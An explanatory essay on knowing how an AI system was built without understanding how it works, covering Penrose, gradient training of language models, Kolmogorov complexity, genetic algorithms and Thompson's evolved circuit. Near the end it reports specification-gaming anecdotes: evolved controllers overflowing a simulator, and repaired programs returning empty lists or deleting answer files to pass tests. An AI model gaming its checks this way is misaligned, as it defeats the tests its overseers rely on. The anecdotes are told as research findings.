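# Knowing how an AI system was built without knowing how it works: neural networks, genetic algorithms and natural selection

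## What it means to know how a system was built but not how it works

Engineers can build a computer system without designing its parts. They write a procedure, run it on many examples or in a simulated environment, and keep the result. Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, are built this way. Their makers can describe the procedure in detail but cannot explain most of what the resulting model does. The *building process* is everything that produces such a system: the procedure, its starting point, the data or environment, and any random choices along the way. The *finished system* is what the process produces, and its *wiring* is the full specification of its parts, their connections and the strength of each connection.

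In a reply to nine critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1996) distinguished knowing how a robot was built from knowing how it is wired. He imagined a robot able to do mathematics. People could know the mechanisms that went into building it, which he listed as artificial neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions over many generations), random inputs, simulated environments, and natural selection acting on the robots themselves. They would not need to know "how the robot's computer-brain is actually supposed now to ...", and Penrose was prepared to accept that the wiring might be almost unimaginably complicated.

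Penrose moved the discussion from the robot to its construction because several critics had objected that an algorithm good enough to reproduce a mathematician's thinking would be far too complicated for anyone to know. He agreed that it would be complicated and asked how it could come about. One of those critics, the roboticist Hans Moravec, had in effect claimed in 1988 that people already knew the mechanisms. Penrose also thought that AI research takes this for granted, since nobody would have reason to attempt AI if its procedures were unknowable. That is reasonable for the procedures, which somebody has to write down, but less obvious for the data and the random choices.

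Penrose spent most of his career at Oxford and is best known for his work on general relativity, which later won him a Nobel Prize. In the book, he aimed to show that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers (1995), one of the nine critics, notes in his review *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the arguments rest on Gödel's theorem, a result in logic about the limits of any fixed set of rules for proving things. Penrose supposes that ordinary computation could produce the robot and tries to derive a contradiction. He thought the mind was still within the scope of science, but that understanding depends on physics nobody has yet discovered. He was still defending this view in 2024, in the conversation recorded in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*.

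### Procedures that learn

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions, definite enough for a machine to follow without using judgement. Penrose, in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), divides algorithms into two sorts. A *top-down* algorithm is a definite procedure for one specific problem, which people know it will solve. Euclid's method, for example, finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. It divides the larger by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. A short proof shows that it always works. A *bottom-up* algorithm has no particular problem built into it. It is more loosely organised and learns by experience, improving gradually until it gives a good solution to whatever problem it is applied to.

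The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that human thinking, including mathematical thinking, uses bottom-up algorithms. Penrose regarded most objections to his use of Gödel's theorem as misunderstandings, but he allowed that Dennett had a genuine point that needed more work to answer. That is why Penrose took an interest in neural networks and genetic algorithms, even though he believed that no computation could produce understanding. He did accept, in his reply to the critics, that natural selection could have been the driving force behind human understanding, provided it favoured a non-computational quality and not some elaborate algorithm.

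A bottom-up procedure still follows rules. Alan Turing (1950) asked how a machine that learns can change its rules, if those rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. His answer was that those rules never change. Learning alters only lesser rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. A bottom-up procedure therefore has fixed instructions for making revisions and a changing layer that those instructions revise.

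Turing's interest in learning was practical. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and he would have been surprised if it needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. He thought it better to program a simple "child machine" and teach it. If the first one learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the child machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He added that the experimenter ought to be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a mutation to cure it. He also recommended including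 a random element. His proposal outlined much of Penrose's list 46 years before Penrose.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He expected the ignorance to be greatest in the later education of a machine that began from a well-tried design. The teacher may know the starting design thoroughly but no longer understand what is going on inside the machine because of everything the teaching has added.

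Turing had little evidence for this forecast. He had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Weights, and what it is to have them

Most of the later evidence comes from neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons after the cells that loosely inspired them. In the standard definition, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function $\sigma$:

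$$\text{output} = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1, $b$ is −1.5, and $\sigma$ gives 1 when the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes "and". If $b$ is −0.5 instead, it computes "or". Anyone who knows the two weights and $b$ can also tell what the unit computes.

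A network feeds the outputs of some units into others, layer after layer. People choose the architecture, meaning how many units there are and how they connect, but not the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to pick good values in advance. They start with random values, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction makes the correct answer slightly more likely.

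Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures. They understood those lines and taught them to students. After training, they also had all of the network's millions of weights and could compute any internal quantity they liked. Yet neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they understood how the processing worked. They could point to the weights and the elementary operations, but they could not otherwise explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, or how a network that plays the board game Go selects one move over another.

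Programs as short as 100 lines usually rely on large software libraries for the hard parts, but a short program can train and run a language model without them. *microgpt*, a February 2026 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents 200 lines of plain Python that do this for a small model of the GPT type. The file contains the procedure for adjusting the weights as well as the network itself, and Karpathy describes everything beyond it as "just efficiency". An earlier project of his is closer to a usable product and still short enough for one person to read. Willison, in *nanochat*, describes it as a complete imitation of ChatGPT, including the web page, in about 8,000 lines, which anyone can train for around $100.

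But the code is only part of the building process. The same 200 lines produce a different network when run on a different set of documents. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that researchers can communicate the architecture and the learning rule in a few equations, but nobody can take in the training data as a whole, even by reading through it. Saying that we know how a network was built therefore often means only that we know the procedure.

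### Process, wiring and understanding

A person can have any one of three kinds of knowledge about a system without the other two. The first is *knowing the building process*. The second is *possessing the wiring*, which means having the full list of parts, connections and connection strengths. The third is *understanding what the wiring does*, which means being able to explain why the finished system gives its outputs, in terms that a person can follow and that remain accurate for new inputs.

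With the two-input unit above, a reader has the wiring and understands it, and it doesn't matter how anyone arrived at the numbers. The makers of a present-day language model know the procedure and have the wiring, but understand little of it. Lillicrap and Kording also imagine someone who receives a trained network without knowing how the learning worked. That person has only the wiring, and can do little with it except run the network on the task it already performs. With Penrose's robot, only the process is available.

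"Unknown wiring" can mean that nobody has a record of the wiring, as with Penrose's robot. It can also mean that the wiring is recorded exactly but people still cannot explain most of what the system does, as with a present-day network. Penrose uses both senses. In one place he writes of not needing to know how the robot is wired up, and in another of an "unfathomable" algorithm, meaning one that people cannot understand. If engineers built his robot with a computer for a brain, its connections would presumably be stored in the computer's memory, where someone could copy them. The robot would then be in the same position as a language model, whereas nobody has recorded the strength of every connection in a human brain.

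Better measurement will help when the record is missing, but when the record is complete, there is nothing left to measure and the system is still hard to understand. Quanta Magazine compares the numbers researchers can extract from a language model to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron. It reports that these numbers are not an explanation and don't let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

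Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for understanding a trained network. They look for an intermediate language in which engineers could describe the network well enough to write it directly, without any learning. A person can surely understand a thing to some useful degree without meeting that standard. Turing's teacher, who can partly predict the pupil, has a little understanding. Researchers who take networks apart have more, for some tasks. They have worked out procedures by which language models do simple arithmetic or retrieve a relevant word from earlier in a sentence. We usually have a network's complete wiring, but understanding it is a matter of degree, so the common remark that nobody understands these systems is somewhat exaggerated.

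### Opacity during training and after it

Philosophers call a system *opaque* when people lack this kind of understanding of it, and Stein and Raidl distinguish two forms. In *prediction opacity*, people do not know what patterns in the world the finished network's weights encode, and so do not know why it gives the outputs it does. In *learning opacity*, people do not understand how the weights change during training, or why certain things happen while they change. An example is "grokking", in which a network abruptly begins to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples.

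Learning opacity is the more surprising of the two, because the designers of a network have full access to its training. They wrote the rule that changes the weights, and they can save every weight after every step. Stein and Raidl conclude that lack of access cannot be the whole problem, and they look for the source of the opacity in the complexity of the process. As with the wiring, someone can have a complete specification of how a network trains without understanding it, and so be unable to explain why the training went as it did.

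The two forms often appear together. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes both how AI models acquire new capabilities and why they behave in certain ways as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". But a developer could have either problem without the other. For example, a training run that nobody can explain could produce a network as simple as the "and" unit.

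Learning opacity does not by itself count against Penrose. When he called the mechanisms knowable, he meant that people could write them down and that a sufficiently able robot could take in the computational details of its own construction. He did not claim that anyone could follow the course of the training and explain each step. A complete specification is enough for his purposes.

That proviso raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can know a building process in full, including its data and random choices, or only the short procedure at its centre. The second is how much someone who did know all of it could work out about the finished system, beyond what they could learn by running it. The third is whether the process is ordinary computation from beginning to end. Penrose set this last condition himself when he called the mechanisms knowable only if an intelligent robot can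 be built within "the general framework of present-day computer-driven ideas". It is not obvious that natural selection, which produced the human mathematicians he was writing about, fits within that framework.

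## How gradient training builds a neural network

Artificial neural networks are the mechanism on Penrose's list that today's language models use. Engineers build nearly all neural networks by gradient training, which starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts. A reader can check a whole round of this training by hand on a network with two weights.

### One round of training

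People begin by choosing the architecture. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 32 billion weights, whose code, data and training logs are public. The model has 64 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 5,120 numbers between layers. People also choose training settings, such as how far each update moves the weights.

The program then draws the starting weights at random. They have to differ because two units that started with the same connections and weights would always receive the same corrections and do the same job. The spread of the random numbers also matters. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned when its starting weights came from one bell-shaped distribution but not when they came from another that differed in a single parameter.

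Next the program runs an input forward through the network and compares the output with the right answer. A *loss function* turns the comparison into one number, and lower is better. When the output is a single number $y$ and the target is $t$, a common choice is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while all the others stayed put. The program uses the gradient to update the weights:

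$$w := w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together, and $:=$ means the value on the right replaces the value on the left. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that people choose, and $\nabla L(w)$ is the gradient at the current weights. The update has a minus sign because the gradient points towards higher loss. Repeating this update is called *gradient descent*.

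### A network with two weights

The smallest two-layer network has one unit in each layer. To keep the arithmetic short, neither unit has a constant term or a function $\sigma$. The first unit multiplies the input $x$ by $w_1$ to give $h$, and the second multiplies $h$ by $w_2$ to give the output:

$$y = w_2 h = w_2 w_1 x$$

Let the input and the target both be 1, the learning rate 0.1, and the starting weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Then $h = 2$, the output is 0.2, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-1)^2 = 0.32$.

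*Backpropagation* finds the gradient by starting at the loss and working back towards the input, multiplying slopes along the way. This is the chain rule of calculus. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is $y - t = -0.8$, and the rest follow from it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h = -0.8 \times 2 = -1.6$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (y-t)\,w_2 = -0.8 \times 0.1 = -0.08$$

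$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,x = -0.08 \times 1 = -0.08$$

Both slopes are negative, so both weights go up:

$$w_1 := 2 - 0.1 \times (-0.08) = 2.008$$

$$w_2 := 0.1 - 0.1 \times (-1.6) = 0.26$$

With the new weights, the output is about 0.52 and the loss about 0.11. Further rounds bring the weights to one of the infinitely many pairs that multiply to 1.

The second weight moved twenty times as far as the first, although the two play equal parts in the product. The network multiplies any change in $w_2$ by $w_1$, which is 2, and any change in $w_1$ by $w_2$, which is 0.1. So each weight's step depends on the other weight. In the second round the slope for $w_1$ is about −0.12, steeper than before even though the error has shrunk by 40 percent, because $w_2$ has grown. Stein and Raidl call this "feedback" and count it among the sources of learning opacity.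 In a large network, every weight's step can depend on the current values of all the others.

### From two weights to 32 billion

A program could find each slope by changing one weight slightly and running the network again. For Olmo 3, that would take 32 billion runs per update. Backpropagation reuses the slopes it has already computed for later layers, so it gets every slope from one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward run.

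Training programs usually average the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. In Olmo 3's main training stage, a batch holds about 8.4 million tokens, so training on 5.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 656,000 updates. The learning rate rises to 0.0006 over the first 2,000 updates and then falls to about a tenth of its peak.

Large models are also usually trained with a refinement of the plain rule. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 16 billion weights using one such refinement, AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's slope and of the slope's square, and uses them to set that weight's step size. It also shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Apart from the shrinking, AdamW's first step would have moved the two weights in the worked example by equal amounts.

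A language model needs a different loss function, because its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Instella's vocabulary has 128,896 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 11.8. Liu and colleagues trained Instella on 7.1 trillion tokens, which brought the loss down to about 1.7. That corresponds to a typical probability of 18 percent for the right token.

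### The stages of a language model

Builders of current language models apply this procedure several times over, changing the data and the loss. Each stage starts from the weights that the one before it produced. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues give these amounts:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
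| Pretraining | Random weights; 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents, code and other text | A base model that continues text |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens each, richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers | A base model with better mathematics and coding |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents | A base model that can take in about 65,000 tokens at once |
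| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million prompts with worked answers | A model that reasons step by step and then answers |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse | A model that favours the better kind of answer |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts with a way to score the answers | The finished model |

In pretraining, the only task is to predict the next token. This produces a *base model*, which can continue text in any style but may well respond to a question with more questions. Most of the human effort at this stage goes into the data. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, duplicates and text in other languages. To choose the proportions of each topic and source, they trained many small networks, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures and used the results to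 predict the best mixture.

The two midtraining runs differed only in the order of the data. One of the resulting networks scored 66.8 on a group of mathematics tests and the other scored 65.4. Ettinger and colleagues then averaged the two networks, weight by weight, and the average scored 69.7. Such steps and the choices people make between runs are as much a part of the building process as gradient descent. For the fine-tuning stage, the team tried four learning rates and merged two of the resulting networks.

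Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but trains the network on examples of good answers. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of these answers for Olmo 3. A complete account of how Olmo 3 was built would therefore have to include those answers or the models that wrote them.

Preference tuning changes the loss so that, for each prompt, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the worse ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Further fine-tuning on the large model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it.

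In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training text. It writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a checking program scores them. For a mathematics problem the score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise; for open-ended conversation another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, its score minus the group's average:

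$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If two answers out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the program discards the group.

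The whole sequence took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Other builders arrange the stages differently. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) started from the weights of an earlier model that had already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and added up to 4 trillion more that included images and sound. They put reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and finished by training the smaller of their two models on a published charter of principles.

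### Where the information comes from

Olmo 3's weights take up about 64 gigabytes, at two bytes each, and the largest language models have trillions of weights. The code that produces such files is much smaller. Karpathy's programs microgpt and nanochat are each less than a megabyte. A network's inner workings can be complicated even if the code that trained it is short.

In information theory, an object is "simple underneath" if it has low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines as "the length of the shortest program that generates that object". A one-line program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full list would generate them.

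Take the training code, the data and the random seed, which is the short number that starts the program's random-number generator. Joined together, they make a program that prints the trained weights: it runs the training and writes out the result. The shortest program that prints the weights cannot be longer than this one, so

$$K(\text{weights}) \le |\text{code}| + |\text{data}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

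where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the bars mean length in bits, and $c$ is a small constant that covers joining the pieces and the choice of programming language. The argument assumes that the training gives the same result every time. On real hardware the timing of the processors can alter the result slightly, and a full description would have to record those accidents as well.

The seed takes a few bytes, even though it determines 32 billion starting weights. If engineers took the starting weights from physical noise instead, the recipe would have to list every one of them. The training data is far larger. Ettinger and colleagues' pool of web text averages about 4.5 bytes per token, so 5.5 trillion tokens come to roughly 25 terabytes, nearly 400 times the size of the finished weights. Although the procedure is short, the data makes the full recipe far longer than a plain list of the weights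 it produces.

Penrose's critics object that the robot's algorithm would be too complicated to know. If they are right, the inequality requires the process that built the algorithm to include something at least as long as the algorithm itself. For networks like these, that would be the training data. A complete specification of Penrose's mechanisms would likewise have to describe the simulated environments in full.

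The inequality sets only an upper limit on how complicated the weights can be. It doesn't prove that they are complicated, since a network could train on 25 terabytes and retain almost nothing. One reason to think that much of their content does come from the data is that, without data, the code and the seed could produce only networks with descriptions of less than a megabyte, which would contain nothing about the world beyond what the programmers had typed. Lillicrap and Kording use balloons as their example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, and nobody could derive these facts from a learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information needed to specify a working model comes from the world, and that much of the world has no short description. They also report that, as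 of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that recognise everyday objects to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

*Prequential coding* measures how much a network has absorbed, using the fact that prediction and compression are the same task. A model that gives the next token a probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss also measures the size of the compressed text. Suppose a sender wants a receiver to have both the training text and the trained network. Both start the same training program from the same seed. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it using a copy that makes the same predictions. Both then train on that batch, which keeps their weights identical, and repeat the process with the next one. At the end the receiver has all the text and the trained network, without the sender having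 sent any weights. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes this method as a single program that outputs both the data and the model.

The compressed size of the training data is the sum of the losses during training. For Instella, a loss of 1.7 is about 2.5 bits per token, so 7.1 trillion tokens take up at least 2.2 terabytes when compressed. That is still far larger than its weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes.

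Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, proposed subtracting from this total the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the finished network. The early batches take more bits because the network has not learned much yet, and these extra bits measure how much information about the data the weights came to hold. This amount can be small. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they encoded all the labels in 4,100 bits, about a fiftieth of their uncompressed size, with a network that reached 99.5 percent accuracy on new images. Someone who already has the images and the code needs only those 4,100 bits to rebuild both the labels and the trained weights. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor guide to how much information they hold.

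For a large language model, this method gives only a rough estimate. If Instella's loss averaged 0.1 more over the whole run than at the end, the extra code length would be about 130 gigabytes, four times the space needed to list the weights. The method also has a logical gap, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out. Both code lengths are upper bounds on a Kolmogorov complexity, and the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound on anything. A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) justifies using the method to bound a different quantity. On average, the extra code length is at least the information needed to single out the trained weights from all those that the same algorithm might have produced from the same inputs. The theorem describes typical runs of a training algorithm, so it does not establish the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular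 network.

Low Kolmogorov complexity does not make a network easy to understand. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning procedure and a seed can regenerate its millions of weights. Those weights are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. Yet Lillicrap and Kording describe Go as a game in which nobody knows a compact way to express how good a position is. They mean a description that a person could use, whereas a program counts as short in Kolmogorov's sense however long it takes to run.

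The same is true of Olmo 3's last training stage, on a smaller scale. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same set of prompts, and the model's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. If the run were perfectly repeatable, a description of the better model would need little more than a new number of steps, but producing that model took 21 more days on 224 processors.

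## How genetic algorithms build programs and circuits

Gradient training relies on small changes to a weight producing small changes in the loss. Many designs can't be adjusted gradually like this. A program, for example, either contains an instruction or doesn't. Genetic algorithms, another mechanism on Penrose's list, need only a way to score each candidate design. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed them in the 1960s and 1970s, borrowing the idea from biological evolution.

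### One generation by hand

A genetic algorithm keeps a *population* of candidates, each written as a string of symbols, usually bits. A *fitness function* gives every candidate a score. The program picks parents at random, with better odds for higher scores (*selection*). It then combines parts of each pair of parents into new strings (*crossover*) and changes a few symbols at random (*mutation*). The new strings replace the old ones, and the process repeats.

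Take four strings of eight bits, and let the score be the number of ones:

| Name | String | Score | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11010010 | 4 | 4/14 |
| B | 01101110 | 5 | 5/14 |
| C | 00010001 | 2 | 2/14 |
| D | 10100100 | 3 | 3/14 |

The program draws four parents and may draw the same string twice. Suppose it draws A, B, B and D, so that C drops out. It pairs A with B and cuts both after the fourth bit, then pairs B with D and cuts both after the second. Swapping the tails gives four children:

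| Parents | Children | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1101\|0010 and 0110\|1110 | 11011110 and 01100010 | 6 and 3 |
| 01\|101110 and 10\|100100 | 01100100 and 10101110 | 3 and 5 |

Finally, the program gives each bit a 1 in 32 chance of flipping, so an average of one bit flips per generation. Suppose it flips the last bit of 10101110, which raises that string's score to 6.

The population now has 18 ones instead of 14. Selection added three of the extra four by replacing C with a second copy of B. Crossover only moves ones between strings, so it added none, but it made a string with six ones when no parent had more than five. Mutation added the fourth, in the last position. Only C had a 1 there, so after C dropped out, crossover alone could not have produced a string with eight ones.

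The draws in this example happened to include B, the best string, but about one time in six they would miss it. Many programs therefore copy the best candidate into the next generation unchanged.

B's score of 5 shows that it is better than A but not which of its bits are responsible. Backpropagation gives far more information because it computes a separate slope for every weight. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also starts from a bare score, but the training program can still compute how each weight affected the probability of the answer. A genetic algorithm has only the scores, so it has to try a great many candidates. But it works on anything someone can score, including a physical device. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) applied a genetic algorithm to a well-studied puzzle about sorting. At the time, nobody had a good account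 of which problems suit genetic algorithms.

### Hillis's sorting networks

A *sorting network* is a list of comparisons that stays the same whatever numbers are being sorted. Each comparison checks the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The puzzle is to find the shortest list that sorts any input. For 16 numbers, Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that it was the best possible. Others reached 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

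Hillis had designed a computer with 65,536 processors, and he evolved a population of 65,536 networks on it for up to 5,000 generations. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparisons, so he gave these to every member of the first population and filled in the rest at random. He scored each network by the share of test sequences it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population became parents. The best network from these runs had 65 comparisons, no better than the one from 1962.

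Hillis saw two causes: the population settled on fairly good networks that almost any change made worse, and after a few generations most of the tests were so easy that nearly every network passed them. So he let the tests evolve as well, in a second population. Each member was a batch of 10 to 20 test sequences, and the batch scored a point for every sequence that a neighbouring network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. Hillis later pictured a network at the top of a small hill, which the tests flattened until the network had to move to another hill. These runs produced a network with 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

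In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said of his evolved sorting programs, "I could see all the lines of code in those programs". They were much more efficient than any he could write himself, but he could not explain why that sequence of instructions sorted numbers. Size was hardly the obstacle, since each comparison takes eight bits to write down and a network of 61 comparisons fits in 61 bytes.

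He could still be certain that such a network worked. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones provably sorts any numbers, and for 16 positions there are only 65,536 such sequences to try. His remark about understanding is weaker evidence than the counts of comparisons, because he was recalling the work 26 years later and the 1990 paper describes no attempt to work out how the network sorts. Someone who did try this with a different evolved system came to understand much more of it, but not all.

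### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire by loading new bits into memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell apart two square-wave tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

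Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to distinguish.

Thompson used an ordinary genetic algorithm. It began with 50 random strings. For each new generation, it copied the best string and bred the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a string, a desktop computer loaded it onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and measured how far the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Thompson had tried a cruder score, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, but those experiments failed because small improvements didn't raise the score.

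The best of the first 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. The last faults disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000. It took two to three weeks, during which he worked on another project.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze them one after another at constant values and kept each one frozen if the circuit still worked as well. It could freeze 68 of the 100 cells together, so the circuit needed only the other 32. Some of those 32 had no path of connections to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

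The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit did worse on a second chip of the same type, too.

The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution. Errors appeared when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. Retellings tend to exaggerate this fragility. For example, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

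Thompson later studied the circuit again with a colleague, Paul Layzell. They found that it responds to how long the wave stays high each time, which is 500 millionths of a second in the low tone and 50 millionths in the high one. They treated the cells as standard logic gates and drew the circuit as three connected parts with feedback loops. A high input blocks the loops in two of the parts, which settle to fixed values within 20 billionths of a second, and the third part holds steady too. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output is correct for the length of the high stretch that just ended, so the circuit appears to measure that length while nothing in it is changing.

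When they checked, the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the high stretch, probes on the internal signals showed no activity, and a detector they built for extremely short pulses found none. A computer simulation of the circuit never performed the task, and neither did a copy made from separate chips.

Thompson and Layzell could explain much of how the circuit worked. When the input drops, the first part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and the other two parts turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second step in simulation. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths between the parts, so freezing them probably upsets delicate delays. Since every high input resets the whole circuit, they also concluded that it was very unlikely to go wrong after long use. They could not identify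 the physical effect that stores how long the input was high, but guessed that it was a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip, slowly charging or discharging.

Another clue came from the circuit's ancestry. The first ancestor that responded to the tones at all had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations between the two had changed only details that a logic diagram omits, such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

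Thompson knew the written procedure completely. He had chosen the population size, the mutation rate and the scoring formula, and he had all 1,800 bits of the result. But those bits describe the chip as a set of logic gates, which is how its makers intended people to use it, and the circuit relied on physical properties that this description leaves out. The process that built the circuit also depended on that particular piece of silicon and the temperature of the room. Someone who repeated the written procedure on another chip, with the same random numbers, would get slightly different scores and could end up with a different circuit.

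Software mostly avoids this problem. People can copy a trained network's weights to another computer and get the same behaviour, apart from small rounding differences. Likewise, in the simulated environments on Penrose's list, the program contains everything that is supposed to affect the score. If his robots developed partly in the physical world, a specification of the process would have to include whatever parts of that world had influenced them. Thompson's case suggests that the engineers might not know which parts those were.

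Other evolved circuits besides Thompson's were also hard to analyse. Layzell and another researcher, Bird, later evolved oscillators, and Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even designs that stayed within the rules were often impossible to understand.

### Surprises that people could explain

Some surprising results can be explained. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from researchers in the field, including one about an experiment Robert Feldt ran in 1997. Feldt wanted to evolve software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The evolved controllers applied such enormous forces that the numbers overflowed the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave the controllers full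 marks.

GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced similar results. In one trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and then it and all the other candidates got perfect scores.

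Feldt's simulator was software, so no stray physics was involved. Its description of the task left nothing out, and anyone could have read the flaw in it. The full text of a procedure can have consequences that its writers haven't noticed. But once the researchers looked, they could explain what had happened in a sentence or two. These anecdotes don't show how often evolved results can be explained, because Lehman and colleagues picked 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection, and a result that nobody could explain would make a poor story.

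### Evolved code that people can read

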